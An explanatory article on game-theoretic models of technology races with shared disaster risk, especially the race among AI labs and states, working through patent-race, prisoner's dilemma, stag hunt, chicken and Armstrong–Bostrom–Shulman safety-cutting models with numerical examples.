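# Game-theoretic models of technology races under shared disaster risk

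## What is a technology race under shared disaster risk?

In a technology race, rival firms, research teams or states each try to be the first to develop something valuable. In some races, an accident would ruin the losers along with the winner. Precautions against such an accident slow a rival down, so a rival that drops them is more likely to finish first. Economists, political scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have built mathematical models of these races, most of them with the race to build advanced AI in mind. They use the models to work out how much safety rivals will give up for speed, and under what conditions rivals might hold back.

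### Games, best replies and equilibrium

The models come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of choices is for each player. When chance affects the outcome, the payoff is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

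Suppose two drug firms are racing for a patent worth $100 million. Each can work at a steady pace or rush, and rushing costs an extra $20 million in staff and equipment. Firms that work at the same pace have even odds of winning, while a firm that rushes against a steady rival wins 80 percent of the time. If both work steadily, each can expect $50 million. If only one rushes, it can expect $60 million ($80 million less the extra $20 million) and its rival $20 million. If both rush, the odds are even again, and each can expect $30 million after the extra cost.

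A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In this example, rushing is the best reply to a steady rival, because it yields 60 rather than 50, and to a rushing rival, because it yields 30 rather than 20. Rushing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a best reply to everything the others might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one here is for both firms to rush. Both would do better if they both kept a steady pace, so an equilibrium can be stable without being good for anyone. Many games have no dominant strategy, and some have several equilibria, in which case a player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

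### The patent races of economics

Economists were modelling races like this one well before anybody applied the method to AI. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, a number of identical firms each decide once how much to invest in research. More investment tends to bring an earlier finish, though luck also matters, and the first firm to finish takes the whole prize. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, restates the model in a convenient form. Firm i chooses a research effort xᵢ, which is also its hazard rate of discovery: the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. If V is the prize, r the rate at which firms discount the future, X the sum of all the firms' efforts and c(xᵢ) the cost of effort, the firm's expected payoff is

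xᵢV / (r + X) − c(xᵢ).

The firm's chance of being first is xᵢ/X. When one firm works harder, X rises and every other firm's payoff falls, but the firm has no reason to consider that loss when choosing its effort. Loury concluded that each firm therefore invests more than is socially optimal, and much of the extra effort duplicates what the others are doing.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, added a running cost to Loury's model, so that a firm pays a lump sum for research at the start and then keeps paying until somebody wins. Loury had found that each firm does less research as the number of firms grows, but with running costs each firm does more. Both models find over-investment. In the later models of disaster, the effect of adding rivals also depends on details that look minor.

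In both models firms choose only once. Vickers objected that this leaves no room for them to react to each other as the race unfolds, and several economists built models to fill the gap. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg and colleagues, 1983) found that a follower should drop out if the leader can be sure of staying ahead, even when the follower's chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) showed that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival. That model had no uncertainty about how research would turn out. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added it and found, in its main model, that the leader makes the greater effort and that both firms' efforts rise as the gap closes.

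In these models, the loser forfeits only the prize and its research spending, and then continues operating.

### What the shared disaster adds

The newer models keep the prize and the rivalry but add two assumptions. The first is a safety–speed trade-off, in which precautions slow development. The second is a shared disaster, an accident that destroys every rival's payoff, whoever caused it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, distinguish their model from the patent-race literature by this common hazard. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, similarly distinguishes his model from the economics of contests, because his contestants compete for the prize but share an interest in avoiding catastrophe. A contestant that shows restraint protects everyone but lowers its own chance of winning.

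Polborn's leading example comes from 1942, when the United States and Germany both had nuclear projects and leading physicists in both feared that a bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, recalled in his memoir that he had thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. He later said he would stop if the odds proved worse than about three in a million. The calculated odds were slightly lower, and the project continued. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, reported that the same fear contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. These are participants' recollections, so they are weak evidence of why either government acted as it did. Polborn also regards Compton's figure as fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model of the explosion. But the case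 has all the parts of the later models: a decisive prize, two rivals, and an accident that would have killed both.

In a version of the two-firm race with shared disaster risk, a firm rushes by skipping precautions rather than by spending extra money. Each firm that rushes adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that wipes out both. Each firm also has an existing business worth $50 million, which survives a lost race but not an accident. If both keep a steady pace, each can expect $100 million from its business and an even chance of the prize. If only one rushes, it could expect $130 million without the danger, but a 10 percent chance of losing everything reduces that to $117 million. Its steady rival can expect $63 million. If both rush, the accident risk is 20 percent and each can expect $80 million. Rushing is still the dominant strategy, since 117 is more than 100 and 80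 is more than 63, and both firms still end up worse off than if both had held back.

A firm that rushes alone improves its odds of winning by an amount worth $30 million, all of it at its rival's expense. The added danger costs the two firms $20 million in total, of which the rushing firm bears $13 million and its rival $7 million. The rushing firm therefore gains $17 million while the pair loses $20 million, which is why firms take excess risk. In this example, rushing is profitable until each rushing firm adds about 23 percentage points to the risk of an accident. Together, the firms would do best to accept no added risk, because finishing sooner doesn't increase the prize or bring any other benefit.

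Economists call a harm that falls on others an externality. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the added danger that a lab's rivals bear, and separates it from the incentive to win the contest. In his illustrative model of three AI labs, racing leads to a higher probability of catastrophe than a common limit on research would. The incentive to win explains 65 percent of the difference if development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance. These figures average over the order in which he removes the two forces, which affects the results considerably. The split also depends on his assumption that racing labs devote half their computing power to making models more capable, which sets the strength of the incentive to win. The distinction is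 useful despite this, because even a lab that bore all the danger it created would still have a reason to hurry, since hurrying takes the prize from somebody else.

With ordinary externalities such as pollution, the more people share the damage, the less of it falls on any one polluter, so each pollutes more. Polborn points out that a fatal accident is different because "dead is dead", and a player's own destruction is just as bad for it however many others are destroyed.

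Models of technology races differ in whose precautions determine the risk of disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. In Polborn's model, it depends on those of the least careful rival, and in Gan's, every lab adds to the risk. Under Polborn's assumption, any rival more careful than the least careful one can relax its precautions to that level without adding danger, so it always gains by doing so. All rivals are therefore equally careless in any equilibrium in which they do not randomise.

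### Shared disasters and private setbacks

Some accidents in a race are private setbacks, which harm only the competitor that took the risk. For example, a firm that skips tests may have to recall its product, and its rivals may even benefit. Some well-known models of AI races assume private setbacks instead of a shared disaster. In the main model of *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a developer that ignores safety moves faster but may lose everything it has earned, while its opponent keeps what it has.

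In the two-firm example, a firm is equally tempted to rush alone whether a disaster would ruin only that firm or both. Either way, it has a 10 percent chance of losing everything and can expect 117. Private setbacks therefore don't make the firms more careful, even though each firm bears the losses from its own mistakes. They do leave the steady rival better off, because it keeps its business in any event and takes the prize if the other firm fails. It can expect 78, compared with 63 when the disaster is shared. When one firm rushes, the pair's combined expected loss is 5 if the disaster is private and 20 if it is shared.

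When Han and colleagues spread the damage among the participants in their model, their results did not change for short races, but individual developers became more willing to take risks in long ones. A finding about one kind of accident, whether from a model or an experiment, therefore needs checking before it is applied to the other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum private risk was 0.9. They might have chosen differently if an accident had also ruined the other player.

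The shared disaster is also an idealisation. Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of 0 if disaster strikes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes the disaster affects all firms equally. Human extinction would fit that assumption, but a serious accident that mainly hurt one company or country would fall somewhere between the two kinds.

### One-shot, dynamic and evolutionary models

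The models also differ in how they treat time and reasoning. In a one-shot model, each rival chooses once, without seeing what the others have chosen. This is the simplest way to find out how the temptation to cut safety varies with the size of the prize or the number of rivals. Armstrong and colleagues use a one-shot model. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, take a related approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), with firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A one-shot model cannot show whether rivals would slow down if they could watch one another, because each rival moves only once.

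Dynamic models can show this because the rivals in them observe and respond to each other as the race goes on. The danger usually enters as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that disaster occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Patent-race models used the same quantity for the chance of discovery. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year amounts to a probability of about 11 percent. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms push a technology forward until they stop, and stopping is final. In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can slow down, pause and start again at any time. The question in both is whether the prospect of a rival's response is enough to restrain each firm.

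In the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues, developers race against each other, and those who do badly tend to imitate those who do well rather than calculate their best strategy. Some developers always follow safety rules, some never do, and others begin safely and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Such a model shows which habits spread by imitation, but it is less informative about a race between two or three well-informed organisations that plan ahead.

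### AI and other races

Most of this work is explicitly about AI, and some recent papers respond directly to statements by the heads of AI companies. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. By September, Amodei was calling for the industry to pace the frontier, meaning to slow development enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* takes up that proposal.

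Four papers suggest in passing that their models have wider uses, but none tests its model against such a case. Armstrong and colleagues designed their model for AI but say that it can apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage. Fudenberg and Koh suggest, in a footnote to each of their two papers, that their firms might stand for the United States and China. Polborn proposes criminal gangs fighting over a city, where each gains by being more violent than the rest but too much violence would bring a government crackdown on them all.

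Other researchers started from competition between states. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states that race to field a powerful military technology at the risk of a disaster that would affect all of them. *The IAEA Solution* models rival powers whose new technologies bring private benefits and widely spread risks. A trailing state can sometimes agree to give up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader, and both sides keep to the bargain without outside enforcement.

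## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken?

The two-firm race with a shared accident risk was a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing was each firm's dominant strategy even though both would have done better if both had kept a steady pace. Many commentators describe the race to build advanced AI the same way and conclude that no agreement to slow down could last, since each side would gain by breaking it.

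Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. If the disaster is bad enough and likely enough, each side may prefer to hold back if its rival does, but to race if its rival races. The race is then a stag hunt. In a game of chicken, each side wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races, like two drivers heading towards each other who each hope the other will swerve. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties for cheating, whereas in a stag hunt it mainly needs to reassure each side that the other will comply, because neither wants to cheat if it trusts the other.

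### The payoffs

Suppose two rivals play a one-shot game in which each either races or holds back. If both hold back, nobody builds the technology and each keeps the status quo, which counts as 0. A rival that races alone is sure to finish first, and if both race, each has an even chance. Finishing first without a disaster is worth W, and finishing second without one is worth L. A disaster gives both sides D, a large negative number. It strikes with probability p if anyone races, whether one side does or both. One side's expected payoffs are:

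| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | (1 − p)L + pD |
| **Race** | (1 − p)W + pD | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD |

Against a restrained rival, racing pays if (1 − p)W + pD is greater than 0. It stops paying at the crossover

p* = W / (W + |D|),

where |D| is the size of the disaster without its minus sign. The worse the disaster is relative to the prize, the lower the crossover.

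If the rival races, the best reply is to race, however terrible the disaster, as long as winning is better than losing. The danger is there whether or not the player also races, so the term pD appears in both entries of the right-hand column and cancels out, leaving racing better by (1 − p)(W − L)/2.

If W = 10, L = 0 and D = −100, the disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the crossover is 10/110, or about 9 percent. The table below gives one side's payoffs at several levels of risk. In its last two rows, the risk is higher when both sides race.

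| Risk of disaster | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 6.7 | −3 | 1.85 | Both prefer mutual racing |
| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −5 | −0.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 0 | −6.5 | −15 | −10.75 | Stag hunt |
| 5% if one races, 15% if both do | 0 | 4.5 | −5 | −10.75 | Chicken |
| 15% if one races, 30% if both do | 0 | −6.5 | −15 | −26.5 | Restraint is dominant |

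At 5 percent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet both sides would prefer the status quo to a race between them. At 15 percent, a side that raced alone would lose 6.5 on average, so it has no reason to break an agreement that its rival is keeping. Below about 4.8 percent, the rivals face no dilemma, since both would rather race each other than hold back together. In this example, the race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is between about 4.8 and 9.1 percent. If losing is worse, with L = −10, the range widens to any risk below 9.1 percent, because mutual racing is then always worse than the status quo.

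*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out almost the same matrix. Its author, who teaches philosophy, assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, but this doesn't affect the crossover, because L does not appear in its formula. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 10 percent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. A few months earlier, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) made the related point that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer.

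The post replies to two writers who thought an agreement hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the temptation to break out of the agreement would be too great. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. He also said that a country that had given up AI could not retaliate if its rival built a safe one in secret. In the matrix, a threshold of 50 percent is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. Ash's worry about secret projects is harder to dismiss. In a stag hunt, building in secret would be against the rival's own interests, but a side that fears the rival might do it anyway still has a reason to race.

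One reader of the post questioned the payoffs, arguing that the gain from winning could equal or exceed the loss from doom if the winner's values came to govern the resources of the reachable universe. The reader doubted that people in power think on that scale, but said a leader might see fast AI development as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. The author replied that governments probably don't reason this way, though the heads of AI companies might. The objection is serious because raising W from 10 to 100 in the worked example raises the crossover from 9 to 50 percent. The reader also thought that losing might not be so bad, since a rival that won would probably share many of one's values. The author agreed and noted that if losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides prefer mutual racing at very low risks, but the crossover does not change.

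The post concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by the AI companies' own reckoning, since Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. But these are estimates of p alone, and don't include how the two men weigh a disaster against a victory. At 10 percent, the worked example is only just a stag hunt.

### How sure each side must be of the other

A stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but a side that expects its rival to race will race too. The name comes from a story by Rousseau, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to relations between states. Hunters who cooperate will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so each must trust the rest to stay. A hunter who voices his doubts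 may make things worse, because the others will suspect that he is about to leave.

The matrix shows how much confidence is enough. Suppose a side believes that its rival will hold back with probability q. If it races and the rival holds back, it gives up p|D| − (1 − p)W compared with holding back. If it holds back and the rival races, it gives up (1 − p)(W − L)/2 compared with racing. Holding back is the better bet when q is above

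q* = [(1 − p)(W − L)/2] / [p|D| − (1 − p)(W + L)/2].

At a risk of 10 percent, a side loses only 1 by racing against a restrained rival, but 4.5 by holding back against a racer. It must therefore be about 82 percent sure (4.5/5.5) of the other's restraint before it holds back. At 15 percent, the losses are 6.5 and 4.25, and about 40 percent is enough. At risks just above the crossover, the race is technically a stag hunt, but each side will hold back only if it is nearly certain that the other will too.

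The value of L affects the required confidence, although it had no effect on the crossover. If losing is as bad as winning is good, as the LessWrong post assumes, the required confidence rises from 82 to 90 percent at a 10 percent risk, and from 40 to 57 percent at a 15 percent risk. The post is right that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make cooperation harder to achieve.

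Jervis thought that the main driver of the security dilemma was how much a state would lose if it were exploited. The security dilemma is his term for a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Jervis's example from technology is the American debate over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about the value of L in the matrix. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

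He suggested several ways to make restraint more likely when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. Inspection can relieve immediate fears and give warning of trouble. The two sides can also break a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither loses much if the other cheats, and each can see how the other behaved before taking the next step. None of this removes the fear that a state which is content now will later have new leaders or new ambitions.

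States can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the outcomes if Britain alone built a railway, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the case where neither built, and Jervis thought this omission had strongly biased the analysis. The option of neither side building is also often missing from the argument that a rival will build advanced AI if we don't.

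When rivals disagree about the risk, one side's alarm is not enough to turn a race into a stag hunt. Suppose one rival in the worked example puts the risk at 5 percent and the other puts it at 15 percent. The optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knows what the optimist believes, it expects the optimist to race and so races too.

### When two racers are more dangerous than one

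We have assumed so far that the second racer adds nothing to the danger. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, where only the winner's precautions matter, and Polborn's, where the least careful rival sets the risk. It doesn't fit Gan's model, where every lab adds to the danger, or a race in which racers take more risks when a rival is close behind.

The race is a game of chicken only if joint racing is markedly more dangerous than solo racing, because only then is a side better off holding back when the other races. In the worked example, suppose the risk is 5 percent with one racer. A side that joins the race gains an even chance of the prize, worth a little less than 5, so it will stay out only if the expected loss from the extra danger is at least that large. With a disaster valued at −100, joining must raise the risk by at least about 4.5 percentage points, to about 9.5 percent.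 The race is therefore a game of chicken if the risk rises from 5 to 15 percent, but still a prisoner's dilemma if it rises only to 8 percent.

If two projects each carried an independent 5 percent risk of disaster, their combined risk would be 9.75 percent, just enough to make the race a game of chicken. If losing were worth −10 instead of 0, each side would accept more risk to avoid losing. Chicken would then require a combined risk above 14.5 percent, so the same two projects would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

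Chicken has two equilibria in which neither side randomises, and in each of them one side races and the other gives way. Each side wants to be the one that races, so it tries to convince its opponent that it will not back down. Jervis describes tactics for doing this, such as making commitments, seeming irrational and pretending not to understand the situation. A state that showed it was going to hold back would reassure its rival in a stag hunt, but in chicken it would encourage the rival to race.

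Restraint is the dominant strategy if racing is dangerous enough even for a lone racer and a second racer adds enough further danger. In the example, this happens when the risk is 15 percent with one racer and 30 percent with two. A reader of the LessWrong post proposed an extreme version called "Doomsday", in which a strike by either side ruins both. The author replied that Doomsday would arise in the post's model only if disaster was certain, but that it could cover the whole upper range of risks if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster.

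### Whether restraint gives up the prize

In the matrix above, a side that holds back gives up any chance of winning. Other researchers assume that somebody will build the technology whatever happens, and that rivals choose only how carefully to proceed. Under those assumptions, a side that shows restraint gives up much less.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI. It receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, less than a half. If at least one accelerates, both payoffs fall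 by c, which represents risks such as loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the payoff from winning and B the payoff from losing. If this gain is greater than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is close to 0, and a country that accelerates alone wins 80 percent of the time, it gains about 3. If c is the expected cost of a disaster with a payoff of −100, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk of disaster is above about 3 percent.

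This is well below the 9 percent of the simple matrix, even though the prize and the disaster are the same size. A country that holds back already has an even chance of the prize, so it has less to gain by breaking an agreement. Although the titles suggest the opposite, the race in the RAND report is easier to turn into a stag hunt than the one in the LessWrong post. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate c, and they present the prisoner's dilemma as one of two possible cases. They argue that the United States and China face it if both believe that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the two countries. He finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

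Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic because in their model it requires the slower country to be more likely to finish first. That requirement follows from their assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They acknowledge that the game would change if joint acceleration raised the risk, and the worked example shows that it could then become chicken even though the faster country is always more likely to win.

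Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, argue that self-interest alone could lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. A state in their model either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. Four variables determine which choice is better:

- the capability gap between the leading state and the one behind it
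- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of a safe win
- technological uncertainty

This last variable measures how easily luck can overturn a lead. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it.

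For two equally capable states, with the winner taking everything and uncertainty set at 0.1, the formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the race is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each state does better by pausing even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less by neglecting safety when it expects luck to play a larger part. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

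Unequal states can adopt opposite policies. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both moved at the same pace, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses and the other state races. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, whereas the state behind has little chance unless it skimps on safety. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It resembles one of the equilibria of chicken, but here the capability gap determines which side gives way.

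Restraint can be the best reply to racing in this model because only the winner's policy determines the risk. A state that pauses might still win, and would then build a safe system. In the RAND report and the LessWrong post, one side's restraint does not reduce the danger once the other has decided to race, so restraint is not a dominant strategy in either model at any risk short of certain disaster.

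Pausing is also attractive in this model because when both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. In the simple matrix, where mutual restraint only preserves the status quo, a race with a 15 percent risk becomes a stag hunt when disaster is 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, 1.6 times is enough if the states are equally capable. Their "moratorium" is closer to a slower, perfectly safe project than to a ban, and states might be less willing to accept an actual ban.

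*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay that presents the paper's case to general readers, accepts that the prisoner's dilemma partly describes competition over arms and technology, but objects that critics of a moratorium rely on a hidden assumption about how harmful losing control would be. The paper argues that states increasingly see this harm as serious, and points to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against a victory, and the thresholds depend on that ratio. The 15 percent risk is the researchers' own reading of expert surveys that asked about various outcomes and produced widely different figures. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus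 that developers can build it safely.

### Choosing again in each round

Two sides in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate more easily if they meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other for breaking an agreement. A race to AGI doesn't quite fit the standard theory of repeated games, since it ends when somebody wins. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version in which the two countries choose their pace in every round. Each round has a fixed chance of producing AGI, in which case the one-shot payoffs apply. If AGI doesn't arrive, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI and play again.

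They begin with countries that must keep the same pace until AGI arrives. Let s be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Mutual restraint is stable if

[(1 − s)/s] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R − F,

where R is what each country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what a country earns per round if it accelerates alone. Suppose the advantage of accelerating alone is worth 3 and c is 2, so that the one-shot race is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. The required difference is small, but it is in an unlikely direction, since a country that moves faster would normally expect better products and more revenue along the way.

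Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. They stress that this works when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and mutual restraint brings higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. Their inequality also implies that, if interim returns are the same at either pace, restraint is stable as long as c is greater than (1 − s)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With the same numbers as before, c is 2 and the right-hand side is 0.3, so restraint holds easily in a race that would be a prisoner's dilemma if the countries chose only once.

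A country that breaks the agreement has an advantage for only one round, and benefits only if AGI arrives in that round. After that, its rival is also accelerating and the odds are even again, but both countries will still suffer the loss c whenever AGI arrives.

In this model, accelerating affects who wins but doesn't make AGI arrive sooner, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's models of pacing, where firms control how fast the technology advances. A round is effectively the time a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. If AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving within that time, the temptation to accelerate is worth 2.1, which is more than c, and the agreement fails. Abraham and colleagues make the same point about verification, that punishment can deter a country from accelerating only if its rival can detect the acceleration.

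## How does competition lower safety in the basic model?

In the games above, each side could only race or hold back. Most developers can also drop some precautions and keep others. Armstrong and colleagues let the teams in their model choose any level of safety, then calculate how far competition will lower it. Their model first appeared in 2013 as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models build on it, including that of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

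### Capability, safety and score

In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, which represents its skill and resources and is drawn uniformly between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. The winner's technology works with probability s, using the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

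A team's payoff is 1 if its own technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's technology works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what teams know. In the simplest version, which is also the safest, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They argue that this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this version as a lower bound, because a real state probably has some idea of how to build the technology it is working on.

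### Where the cutting stops

Suppose all the teams have chosen the same level of safety, s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a small amount, ε. Its score rises by ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, and the chance of such a near miss is about ε/μ, whatever the number of teams. Winning is worth s to the team, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win brings it es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore

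ε × es/μ.

The cut also makes the team's own technology more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. That matters only if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Cutting stops paying when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the formula gives a value of 1 or more, so every team chooses full safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with enmity and the number of teams.

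When two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 are both fully safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.50. If one team cuts its safety to 0.7, its technology works only 70 percent of the time, but the team wins 75.5 percent of the time, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.53. The table gives one team's payoff for this and other choices.

| Own safety | Rival's safety 1 | Rival's safety 0.7 | Rival's safety 0.5 |
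|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.245 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.529 | 0.350 | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.340 | 0.250 |

A moderate cut in safety benefits a team whose rival is fully safe, but a cut all the way to 0.5 does not. If 1 and 0.7 were the only levels available, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. If the only levels were 1 and 0.5, it would be a stag hunt, and two teams that trusted each other could both stay fully safe. But teams can choose any level, so a team with a fully safe rival can always gain from a smaller cut. The best reply to a fully safe rival is about 0.82, the best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to that is 0.62, and the sequence continues down towards 0.5. At 0.5, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both were fully safe, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

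Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, in which each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others. In the model, all the teams choose at once, so the ratchet explains why no higher level of safety is stable, but it is not a prediction of how a race would unfold.

Teams stop cutting safety at some point because a less safe technology is a less valuable prize. When both teams are fully safe, a cut of 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01, against an expected loss of 0.005. At a safety level of 0.5, the same extra chance is worth only 0.005, because winning leads to disaster half the time. *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, similarly points out that if precautions were purely a disadvantage, as Bostrom's description of the model could suggest, no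 team would take any, with or without competition.

In this example, a team loses nothing when its rival causes a disaster, because with e = 1 it would also get 0 if the rival won safely. The excess risk therefore comes entirely from the contest for the prize, not from what Gan calls the hazard externality. If enmity were lower, a disaster caused by the winner would also destroy something of value to the loser.

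### When skipping precautions buys little speed

The capability weight, μ, determines how much a team can gain by dropping precautions. Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one point. If capabilities range over only 0.2 points, a team that drops a fifth of its precautions is certain to beat even the most capable fully safe rival. If capabilities range over 10 points, the more capable team nearly always wins, and dropping precautions makes little difference.

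With two teams and e = 1, the results are:

| Capability weight μ | Safety of each team | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 2 or more | 1 | 0% |

At μ = 2, a fully safe team that gave up a tenth of its safety would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent. But it would also cause a disaster in about 5 percent of all races, so it would gain nothing. The race is safe even though competition is as fierce as in the other rows and each team still regards losing as no better than a disaster.

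*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets μ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, so policy can do little to change it directly. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. This is probably their most practical suggestion for a race whose competitors refuse to cooperate, though it requires knowing in advance which approaches those are. They give no estimate of μ for AI.

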